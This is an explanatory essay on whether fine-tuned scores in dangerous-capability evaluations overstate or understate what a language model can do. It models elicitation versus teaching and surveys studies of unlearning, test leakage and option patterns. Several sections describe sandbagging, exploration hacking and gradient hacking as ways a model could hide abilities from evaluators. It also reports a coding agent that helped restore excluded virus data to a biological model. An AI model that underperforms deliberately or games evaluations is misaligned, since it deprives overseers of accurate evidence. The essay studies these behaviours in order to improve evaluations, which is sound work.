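# Is fine-tuned performance an upper or a lower bound on what an AI model can do?

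## What fine-tuning does in a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do, as distinct from what it ordinarily does. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before they release a model. They look in particular for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Evaluators often fine-tune the model first, which means training it further on the kind of task they want to test. They then treat its score as an estimate of the most the model could do. Release decisions can depend on this estimate, which may be too high or too low.

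Suppose a model gets 26 out of 100 four-choice virology questions right, about what guessing would give. An evaluator then trains it on several hundred other virology questions with their answers, and it gets 65 right on a fresh set of 100. The model may have known most of the virology before the training but failed to produce it when tested. In that case the 26 was badly misleading, and the training was elicitation, which means bringing out a capability the model already has. Alternatively, the model may have learned the virology from the training examples, which would make the training teaching, because it gave the model knowledge it did not have. The 26 was then about right, and the 65 measures a new model that the evaluator made.

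Experimenters have produced both situations on purpose. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model Meta has released for anyone to download. It answered 70% of the questions in WMDP-Bio, a public four-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge, including virology. They then applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, and the scores fell to between 24% and 32%. After the most effective of six attacks on the models' internal workings, seven of the eight models scored between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning was especially effective. It used biology papers, so some of the gain could have come from new learning, but this is unlikely to be the main cause because as few as 16 training steps could undo the unlearning.

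In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications) out of the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they took a model trained on the unfiltered text and suppressed its knowledge of the subject afterwards. Both kinds of model scored low. The researchers then fine-tuned both on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the test. The suppressed models' scores rose quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A low score before fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether a model never learned the material or learned it and had it suppressed.

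### Weights, prompts and two kinds of training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Training sets the weights, while prompting changes only the input text, which may be a bare question or may include instructions and worked examples. In one of their tests, O'Brien and colleagues put sixteen solved questions before the one they wanted answered. A model's default score is its score when an evaluator prompts it without any further training.

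Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example answers. For each example, the training software computes the probability the model gives to the correct answer, then adjusts every weight slightly to raise it, and repeats this over the whole set. On four-choice questions, this moves probability towards the right letter. The model may become more likely to attempt the question and to reply with a letter instead of an essay, and it may also learn the fact in the example, but the procedure does not separate these effects.

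In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, an answer key or a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. RL therefore suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write one. It can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally.

Most released models have had safety training that leads them to decline requests that look dangerous. A helpful-only model is a version that its developer has trained to comply with all requests, so that refusals do not lower its score. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic tests such "safety-off" variants because it assumes that someone who stole the weights could remove the safety training.

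Evaluators keep training questions separate from test questions because a model tested on its own training examples may only be repeating memorized answers. A random split prevents this, but it does not make the two sets independent, since different questions can rely on the same information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found the published WMDP questions unsuitable for their experiments partly for this reason, and had to prepare a version with less overlap. When a training question reveals the answer to a test question, the score goes up even if the original model lacked the fact.

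### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Evaluators need a definition of capability that separates what a model can do from what it did in a particular test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it does this under at least one reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable only if it does not itself effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

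The condition matters in biology. When O'Brien and colleagues placed a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models answered well, though they had never learned the material. Under the definition of Greenblatt and colleagues, those models have the ability to read but not the knowledge. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a prompt with a dozen solved virology questions, which shows the model the format and may also give it a relevant fact or two.

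A capability is hidden from a person or organisation if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but they don't know that prompt. This makes it hard to prove that a capability is absent, because even after a thousand failed prompts, the next one might work. The definition deliberately covers only what a user could draw out of a model through its ordinary interface, or what a misaligned model could use by itself. It excludes abilities that the model lacks but that someone with the weights could easily train into it. Below, "latent capability" means what the original weights could do under the best reasonable prompt.

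### Why a low default score is weak evidence

High scores are stronger evidence about a model's abilities than low scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, asks about troubleshooting in the virology laboratory. When the test came out in 2025, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 52% for the model Beam and 21.1% for experts on the part of the test that needs no images. Such a result is enough to conclude, without fine-tuning, that a model has a good deal of practical virology knowledge. Inferring ignorance from a low score is much less reliable, because a model can answer wrongly for many other reasons.

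Refusal is the easiest of them to see. A refused question scores zero, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* advises reading accuracy on a related pathogen test alongside the refusal rate and the accuracy with refusals excluded. One refusal can also lead to others. In a 2023 exercise, participants asked a safety-trained Llama-2 model for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus, and one early refusal often led the model to refuse later questions that were not overtly malicious.

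A model may also know a fact but do badly because of the question's format, such as when it must reply with a single letter or the layout is unfamiliar. Deeb and Roger describe earlier work in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information just by changing the format of the questions. The wording of the prompt can also affect performance. Even the untouched Llama model in the experiments of Che and colleagues went from 70% to 75% under the best of five prompt-based attacks, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model trained on human writing may respond to a strange task with what a person would plausibly have written, even where it could do better.

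A model may also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary failure and safety-motivated refusal, because a sandbagging model has the capability and suppresses it strategically, depending on context. Researchers can train models to sandbag. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), a small model was trained with RL to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained a cue that an evaluation was under way. It scored 85% without the cue and 4% with it. A score so far below chance reveals the sandbagging, because a model has to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently. Sandbagging is harder to detect when the model copies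 the mistakes of a weaker one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built such models, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest ones.

Using a helpful-only model addresses refusals but not necessarily other causes of underperformance. Redwood Research argues that helpful-only training can remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance will appear in many of the training tasks. If a model held back only on the few most sensitive tests, the training would have nothing to correct. Taylor and colleagues trained their underperforming models not to refuse, and this did not restore the missing performance.

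### How evaluators came to fine-tune

Training on the test task itself is meant to solve that last problem. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made the argument in a 2023 post that both Greenblatt and colleagues and Redwood Research refer to. When an evaluator only asks questions, nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that can recognise the test could deliberately answer wrongly. The evaluator has to assume that the model is not gaming the test, without any evidence from the test itself. Fine-tuning penalises wrong answers, so each time the model withholds an answer during training, the resulting update makes withholding less likely.

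According to Hubinger, how much this helps depends on the kind of training. RL can reinforce successful behaviour only if the model produces it at least once, so a capable model could hide an ability by never trying it, a tactic called exploration hacking. Supervised training on correct answers avoids this problem because the evaluator supplies the good behaviour. His example was a set of multiple-choice questions on biological weapons, split at random into training and test sets. To hide its ability there, a model would have to use its behaviour to steer the updates to its own weights, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger thought this so difficult that evaluators could probably trust such tests until models were well beyond human level. He limited the claim to capabilities, since a fine-tuned model's answers don't show what the original would choose to do.

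Redwood Research objects that evaluators should worry more about ordinary training failures. Training may need more examples than anyone has, or the human demonstrations may not suit the way the model works best. Hubinger's description of the multiple-choice case raises a second problem. He presents it as a test of whether a model trained on the task can learn the necessary knowledge, which is different from whether that knowledge was already in the weights. Even if training defeats concealment, it may also teach the model something new.

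Researchers mixed elicitation and teaching from the beginning. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) started with a version of Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights, from which other developers had already removed the refusals, and fine-tuned it further on published virology papers. Removing refusals elicits abilities the model already has, but training on virology papers can also add new knowledge. The mixture makes sense for a study of what misusers might do with downloadable weights, since they could do the same, but the result doesn't measure the knowledge already in Llama-2 when Meta released it.

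Since then, company policies and regulation have adopted the aim of not underestimating a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, lists "full capability elicitation" among the elements common to leading developers' safety policies. A later version counts twelve developers with such policies. Under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers should use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and matches what likely misusers could manage. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code gives fine-tuning as an example, alongside better prompts, tools and more computing time per question. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the test task as a precaution against sandbagging. In their experiments, training on a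 single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model built to underperform. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents adversarial fine-tuning as a test of the model's "upper-bound capabilities". Le and colleagues, following Che and colleagues, write that prompting gives a lower bound on capability, whereas changing a model's weights or internal activity gives more conservative, upper-bound estimates. The lower bound is secure, because if a prompt gets the answer without supplying it, the model could do at least that much. The upper bound is an estimate, and its reliability depends on the task.

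### Why knowledge questions look like the best case

Treating fine-tuned performance as an upper bound seems most natural for questions of fact. The answers are short, so an evaluator can easily collect hundreds of correct examples and mark the results with a program. There is also little room for a clever strategy that the examples don't show. Longer tasks leave more room for such strategies. Redwood Research notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training those agents to copy the humans might well make them perform worse.

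*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* proposes that if people can check whether a model has done a task, they can usually rule out that it is holding back. The hypothesis allows for exceptions, which evaluators would need to identify in advance.

If a model has been fine-tuned to answer factual questions and still gets one wrong, the fact can seem to be missing from its weights. It seems that the weights either contain the year the World Health Organization was founded or don't, and practice on other questions will not reveal whether it was 1948 or 1949.

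Real tests only partly fit this picture. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, almost twice the rate of guessing, so training can raise a model's score by teaching it how the questions are written. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. The Virology Capabilities Test includes troubleshooting laboratory protocols, which requires reasoning as well as recall, and practice may improve reasoning in ways that it cannot improve a memory for dates. Even with clean data, the inference needs justification. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers what it calls the best case, question-and-answer pairs with training and test sets drawn from the same source, and asks whether the fine-tuned score is then sure to be an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The answer depends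 on whether one means the capabilities of the original weights or those that training could add.

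## Which quantity a fine-tuned score bounds

What a model can do on a test can mean any of three scores. The model's latent capability, L, is the score it would get with its original weights and the best reasonable prompt. Its trainable capability, C(B), is the highest score anyone could reach by training and prompting it within a budget B of data, money and expertise. The fine-tuned score, F, is the score the model gets on held-out questions after one particular training run. An evaluator can measure only F directly, but safety decisions usually depend on L or C(B).

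L cannot be higher than C(B), because one option within B is to leave the weights alone and use the best reasonable prompt, which gives L. This holds even if people don't know that prompt and searching for it would exceed the budget, since C(B) is the best result that lies within the budget, whether or not anyone would find it.

F ≤ C(B) also holds, as long as the training run stayed within the budget B. C(B) is the highest score that any use of that budget can achieve, and the training run is one such use.

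A measured score can still exceed C(B) by luck. If a model would get 61% of an endless supply of similar questions right, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of about five points. On the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept, it would be under two points. Picking the best of several runs makes the problem worse. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good training recipes and the resulting models make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 scores on a 100-question test will be about nine points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the recipe on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

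F can be higher or lower than L. Training may add facts the model lacked, which pushes F above L, or fail to bring out facts the model already has, which leaves F below L, and a single run can do both. F is a lower bound on C(B), but it is an upper bound on L only if the run added at least as much as it failed to bring out.

The default score is a lower bound on L, so if F is clearly below the default score, F is also below L and the run was bad. But a large gain over the default score doesn't show that F has reached L.

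### Two models with the same score

Suppose that each question on a four-choice test depends on one fact. Let k be the share of the tested facts that the original model knows, in the sense that the best reasonable prompt would bring them out. Let e be the share of those known facts that fine-tuning brings out, and let t be the share of all tested facts that the training newly taught. The fine-tuned model then knows the answers to a share s of the questions:

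s = ek + t

It guesses on the others and gets a quarter of them right, so its score is

F = s + (1 − s)/4

Replacing s with k in the same formula gives the latent capability, L = k + (1 − k)/4. The table shows the results of both formulas for three imaginary models.

| | Known at the start (k) | Share of those brought out (e) | Newly taught (t) | Fine-tuned score (F) | Latent capability (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
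| Model A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.475 |
| Model C | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Before fine-tuning, Model A stores 60% of the tested facts and Model B stores 30%. Fine-tuning lets Model A use four-fifths of its stored facts and adds no new ones. It lets Model B use all of its stored facts and adds another 18% of the tested facts. Both models can then answer 48% of the questions from stored facts, and random guessing among four options on the rest raises both scores to 61%. With the same guessing, but full use of the facts stored before fine-tuning, Model A would score 70% and Model B 47.5%. The fine-tuned score therefore underestimates Model A's latent capability by 9 points and overestimates Model B's by 13.5 points.

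The gain from fine-tuning may not distinguish the two models either. If an ordinary prompt brings out a fifth of what Model A knows and two-fifths of what Model B knows, each model initially recalls 12% of the answers and has a default score of 34%. An evaluator would see both scores rise by 27 points and could not tell that one model had learned nothing.

Subtracting L from F shows when the fine-tuned score is high enough to be an upper bound:

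F − L = ¾ [t − (1 − e)k]

F is at least as high as L exactly when t ≥ (1 − e)k, the share of tested facts that the model knew but the run failed to bring out. For Model A this share is 0.12 and the run taught nothing, so F is below L. For Model B it is zero, so any teaching puts F above L.

In Model C the two errors cancel, so F equals L. But the fine-tuned model is still missing a quarter of what the original knew, and new facts make up the difference in the total. That would matter to an evaluator worried about a few particular facts rather than the average.

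If evaluators choose training data that cannot teach any of the tested facts, t is zero and F cannot exceed L, so the fine-tuned score is a lower bound on latent capability. To get an upper bound from such a test, they need an independent reason to think e is high. With a fine-tuned score of 61% and no teaching, L is at most 70% if the training brought out at least 80% of the known facts. If it might have brought out only half of them, L could be as high as 97%.

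Real tests differ from this simple model in ways that affect the result. A fine-tuned model that has learned to choose the longest answer, for example, could do much better than 25% on the WMDP-Bio questions it doesn't know. If choosing the longest answer gets 46% of those right, as it does on the whole test, a model that knows 30% of the facts would score about 62% without learning any biology. Some questions also need more than one fact. If training brings out each of two facts with 80% probability, independently, it brings out both only 64% of the time. A run that works well on simple recall may therefore miss much more on questions that combine several facts.

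### Why the budget has to be stated

C(B) is hard to interpret unless B is specified. In a January 2025 exchange on an AI safety forum, one participant wondered whether any evaluation would avoid saturation, meaning scores close to the maximum, if the evaluator fine-tuned the model on enough data. The participant expected that fine-tuning on a billion tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant papers would greatly improve performance on a virology test. This might happen even if the papers were already in the model's original training data, because the model would have seen them again so recently. With unlimited data, a developer could get almost any large model to score highly on almost any test of knowledge. The score would then be weak evidence about the model the developer started with.

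How much an evaluator should fine-tune a model depends on what the evaluation is for. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets customers send prompts, it can judge whether that service is safe without measuring what further training could add. If it also sells fine-tuning, the evaluation should include whatever training its checks would let through. If the concern is theft, the evaluator should assume that the thieves will train the model on the task they care about. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the evaluator should assume the same of people who download them. The developer also has to test such a model before release, because it can't remove a dangerous capability from copies people have already downloaded.

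This answers the objection about saturation, but it goes slightly too far in dismissing fine-tuning for models that customers can only prompt. For such a model, C(B) is L plus whatever users can gain by putting their own documents in the prompt. The evaluator still has to estimate L, and prompts alone may not reveal it. Fine-tuning can help if the evaluator keeps track of what the training taught the model.

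Stating the budget also shows how the evaluator's resources differ from a potential misuser's. F is a lower bound on what could be achieved with the evaluator's budget. An evaluator with thousands of expert-written answers might get a score that no misuser could reach. But a misuser with a smaller budget might still beat the evaluator by choosing a better training method, since F comes from one run and C(B) from the best possible one. A larger evaluator budget therefore makes it more plausible, but not certain, that F exceeds the misuser's C(B).

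Budgets also change over time, and expertise is becoming easier to obtain. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a 2026 case study with Evo 2, a biological AI model trained on genomes. Its developers had left the sequences of human-infecting viruses out of the training data as a safety measure. Someone who was not an expert in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fine-tune Evo 2 on the missing data in a weekend, and the agent never refused. GovAI thinks the risk from Evo 2 itself is probably low because other public biological models already outperform it. But an evaluator who had excluded this kind of training from B because it required a specialist would now have to include it.

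Redwood Research suggests repeating evaluations at intervals to account for improvements in training methods and the software around models. This works while the developer controls the weights and can react to a worrying result. Once the weights are public, the developer has to guess how large future fine-tuning budgets will be.

### What people mean by an upper bound

Taken literally, the claim that fine-tuned performance is an upper bound means that the model can do no better than F. This is backwards for C(B), because another run with the same budget might do better. For L, the claim is true whenever t ≥ (1 − e)k, but an evaluator cannot tell from the score whether this condition holds. The literal reading has some merit, because fine-tuning removes many ordinary causes of underperformance, such as refusals and unfamiliar formats. Any teaching that occurs also raises the score, and overestimating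 is the safer error. For short factual questions with plenty of good training data, F may well exceed L in most cases, but this is an empirical claim about one kind of test and needs evidence about both e and t.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, offered a weaker reading in a comment on *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), which found that fine-tuning worked much less well with one chess notation than with another. Chan thought the post's original title overstated the result, but he agreed that evaluators should be very careful about treating any particular run as an upper bound. Small changes to the set-up or an unlucky random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) can make a large difference. He still found it plausible that serious work on fine-tuning brings out capabilities more efficiently than equally serious work on prompting.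 He suggested that this is closer to what people mean when they call fine-tuned performance an upper bound.

His reading compares fine-tuning with prompting for the same effort. If it is right, an evaluator with a month to work will usually get closer to C(B) by fine-tuning than by writing prompts, but both results are still lower bounds on C(B). For L, prompting has an advantage, because a reasonable prompt can never take the score above L, whereas fine-tuning can. The weaker reading is a good reason to fine-tune, but it doesn't show how far the fine-tuned score falls below C(B).

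Chan made a related point about METR's tests of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in late 2024. No number of failed prompts can prove that a model lacks an ability, so arguments that it does tend to assume that the testers tried as hard as anyone could after release. Chan considered this assumption almost certainly false, because far more people use a model than test it. METR's experience with the earlier o1-preview suggests how much testers can miss. A few days of work substantially improved the model's performance on tasks it carried out as an agent, and better supporting software improved its coding further after release.

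As a remedy, he proposed giving testers an advantage over users, such as a model without refusal training or a small amount of fine-tuning. He noted that OpenAI had done this in its early biology evaluations by giving experts a version that did not refuse, but that such substantial advantages were rare. The aim is to make F at least as high as the users' C(B). This is sensible when people can only prompt the model. If they can download the weights, they can remove the refusals and fine-tune too, so testers no longer have an advantage.

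Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that places an upper bound on how well a model might perform a task, and similar tasks, in a particular deployment. It distinguishes two purposes. "Human-bounding" elicitation bounds what a human adversary could get from the model by modifying it or interacting with it, so its target is C(B), with B set to the adversary's resources. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation addresses the danger that something in the model's real working environment will trigger behaviour that the tests did not show. Its target is closer to L, since the weights stay the same and only the inputs change.

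Under this definition, the evaluator has to say whose performance the score should bound and in what setting. The definition also explains why an evaluator might accept some teaching, since a procedure that adds knowledge can still give a valid, though looser, upper bound on L. A looser bound might lead a developer to restrict a harmless model because of capabilities that the developer's own training added, as could happen with Model B. The definition's drawback is that a fine-tuning run counts as elicitation only if it succeeds, which the evaluator has to show separately. A reader who sees that a company "elicited" a capability may easily assume that the company has shown this. In its ordinary sense, "elicitation" doesn't imply success.

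### Bringing out and adding

That ordinary sense needs a boundary between the capabilities a model has and those it lacks. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) draw it around a model's "accessible support", meaning everything the model can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour within that support more reliable, and creation if it brings new behaviour within reach. They need these limits because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts almost any model would count as capable of almost any answer.

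Their argument starts from a common form of RL, in which training rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If p₀(y|x) is the original probability of response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) is the reward, the ideal result of this training is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where q is the new probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. The training multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows with the reward. It can make a rare response common, but it cannot do anything with a response whose original probability is zero.

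The multiplication can produce sudden improvements. Suppose the right response has a probability of 0.1%, a common wrong one has 50%, and the right one gets one more point of reward than the wrong one. With β at 0.2, the right response ends up about a third as likely as the wrong one. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 44 times as likely. Test scores would jump, although the original model would already have given the right response about once in every thousand attempts. Li and Liu call this "tail reweighting" and warn that people easily mistake it for a new capability. They suggest sampling many responses from the original model to see whether the successful behaviour appears.

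They also describe one easier situation and two harder ones. In the easier one, the model already behaves as desired most of the time, and training only makes it more consistent. In the first harder one, success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so repeated sampling won't reliably succeed and the model needs search, tools or rewards for partial progress. In the second, the model cannot produce the behaviour at all without new information or a different learning process.

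The name of the training method therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned anything new. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can teach a model things it would never have produced, and RL with a strong penalty may only reweight its existing responses, even though people often describe SFT as imitation and RL as discovery. For SFT, Li and Liu emphasize where the example answers came from and how well they cover the task. They conclude that better performance after training isn't enough to show that a model has gained a new capability. Models A and B illustrate the same problem, since both gain 27 points.

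Accessible support also covers suppressed knowledge that a little unrelated training recovers but no reasonable prompt does, a case the definition of L handles badly. By that definition, the model lacks the capability, and the formula for F would have to count the recovered facts in t even though the training didn't teach them. Li and Liu would call the recovery elicitation if it needed only a small change to the model, because their budgets allow some training. This seems closer to what an evaluator wants to know about suppressed knowledge. However, what counts as accessible depends on the budgets chosen, and Li and Liu say that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no single way to measure it.

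Their sampling check suits long tasks better than questions of fact. A model is unlikely to write a working program of several hundred lines by accident, so even one success in a thousand attempts is good evidence that it had the ability. On a four-choice question, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of choosing the right letter at least once in 16 attempts. Asking for a written answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A model that knows only that the World Health Organization was founded in the twentieth century will name 1948 about once in a hundred tries, and a user without an answer key could not tell which try was right. For factual knowledge, the important question is whether the model already favoured the right answer over plausible wrong ones before the training.

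## How fine-tuning can add knowledge the model lacked

A fine-tuned score exceeds the model's latent capability when it gains more from what training teaches than it loses from existing ability that training fails to bring out. In the virology example, the several hundred training questions could raise the score in a few ways. Some test questions may be rewordings of training questions, and others may have answers that follow from the training facts. The right options may share a pattern, such as being longer than the wrong ones, which a model can learn without learning any virology. Training may also give the model practice in a skill the test requires.

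### Test questions in the training data

Suppose the training set includes the question "In what year was the World Health Organization founded?" and the test asks when the WHO was established. A model that didn't know the date before training can learn it and get the test question right. If a tenth of the test questions have near-copies like this in the training set, and the original model knew 30% of the facts those questions test, training can teach it the other 70%. Those newly learned facts cover 7% of the test, but they add only about five percentage points to the score on a four-choice test, because the model would have guessed a quarter of them correctly without training.

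Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data isn't enough to prevent leakage. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, describes three ways for test information to reach a model. Items from the same source can end up in both the training and test sets, as when one virology paper supplies a question for each. Near-duplicates can be worded differently enough that a search for matching text misses them. And repeatedly checking the same test set while adjusting the training can inflate the score, as picking the best of 20 runs does.

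Some developers now check for several kinds of overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about five million possible pairs. It checked for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks that overlapped in meaning.

Training examples can also leak a sequence of actions. In the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, one test was to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against a program that always responded to the same moves in the same way. Two of the ordinary models, which nobody had trained to underperform, won or drew only 5% and 28% of games. Training on a single successful game brought most models close to 100%. They could succeed every time by repeating the moves in the example, so the new score is weak evidence of how well they could play against other opponents.

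### Answers that follow from the training facts

Even if no test question resembles a training question, a model may be able to work out the answer from what it has just learned. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They took facts from a biomedical database and an academic one, and checked that six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could recall at most 6% of them. They trained the models on these facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts.

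In one biomedical example, the training data included the facts that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. After training, the models recalled about 99% of the individual biomedical facts but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the questions that required combining them. The researchers had removed questions the models could already answer, so all of these correct answers were due to training.

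The models did much better when two facts had the same answer. If two drugs had the same carrier protein in the training data, for instance, the models had to name the protein that carries both. Accuracy on biomedical questions of this kind was 77% to 87%. The models had already learned to give that answer for each drug separately, so they could often answer the combined question correctly by repeating it.

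The low accuracy on chained questions may partly reflect the training method. When Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the first item in the chain from one layer to another, accuracy rose to between 32% and 54%. The copying added no information, so the models had stored more than they could use. A training method based on the same idea nearly doubled the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5. Larger models that reason in writing before they answer might also combine facts more reliably, because they can write down the intermediate step.

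If an evaluator randomly splits questions on a narrow subject into training and test sets, the model will therefore probably be able to infer some test answers from the training set, especially where training and test questions share an answer. A held-out-facts test avoids this by testing only facts that cannot be inferred from the training set.

### Patterns in the test itself

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question. They then tested it on new sets of options, again with the questions hidden. Its accuracy was well above guessing on several widely used tests:

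| Test | Random guessing | After training on the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

The model had some of this ability before the training. With only a prompt, it scored 23% on the MMLU-Pro options, so fine-tuning added 18 points. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong answers written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers.

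As in the earlier longest-answer example, these patterns help mainly on questions the model couldn't otherwise answer. If the 18-point gain applied equally to all such questions, a model that could already answer 30% of the questions would gain about 13 points, and one that could answer 80% would gain less than 4. Chandak and colleagues note that a model given the question doesn't always use such shortcuts, so these figures are probably too high.

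Some patterns matter less. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), a baseline that ignored the question and chose the option most often correct in the training data scored 28%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Filtering the test may not remove the patterns, because different models can detect different ones. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes filtering a set of legal questions by removing those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reliably answer from the options alone. Claude's score with the questions hidden fell from 38% to 20%. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still answered 52% of the remaining 8,128 items correctly under the same condition. O'Brien and colleagues filtered WMDP-Bio with three models, which should catch more patterns than one, but a fourth model could still find others.

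*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that succeeded without seeing the question, and concluded that some of it showed legitimate and even impressive abilities. But a virology test is supposed to measure knowledge of virology, and a gain from reading the options better would still overstate that knowledge.

Chandak and colleagues recommend hiding the options instead. In their method, answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it matches the reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured how well the results of answer matching and multiple choice agreed with whether the model could produce the right answer itself, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because the model got credit for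 problems it couldn't solve. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the checker. Hiding the options prevents a model from exploiting them, but it doesn't address leaked questions or inferred answers.

### Practice in a skill

A model may understand that each step of a serial dilution makes a solution ten times weaker but get the arithmetic wrong over six steps. After fine-tuning on a few hundred worked examples, it might solve new dilution problems without having learned anything about viruses. Fine-tuning has taught the model this skill only if no reasonable prompt would have produced the right calculation before.

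Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much practice can affect comparisons between models. They studied 56 base models, which have not yet been turned into chatbots. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

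The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same questions before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on each test. Older models improved the most, and some rose from chance level to well above it. Newer models had apparently already received much similar training, because developers had begun to include instructions and question-and-answer material in the original training data.

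On MMLU, the newer models' advantage seems to have come from the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the test, taking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability instead of asking for a letter, and the gap fell from about 7 points to less than 1. Newer and older models did about equally well on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use this second method. When the researchers rewrote these as multiple-choice tests, the newer models moved ahead by 11 to 12 points. The questions and answers were the same, so memorized test data could hardly explain the difference.

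These models are now old, but results like theirs are still hard to interpret. When models score equally after the same training, the training may have brought out abilities they already had, or it may have taught them all the same new skill. For MMLU, the change of format makes elicitation the better explanation. There was no such check for GSM8K, and training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model a lot.

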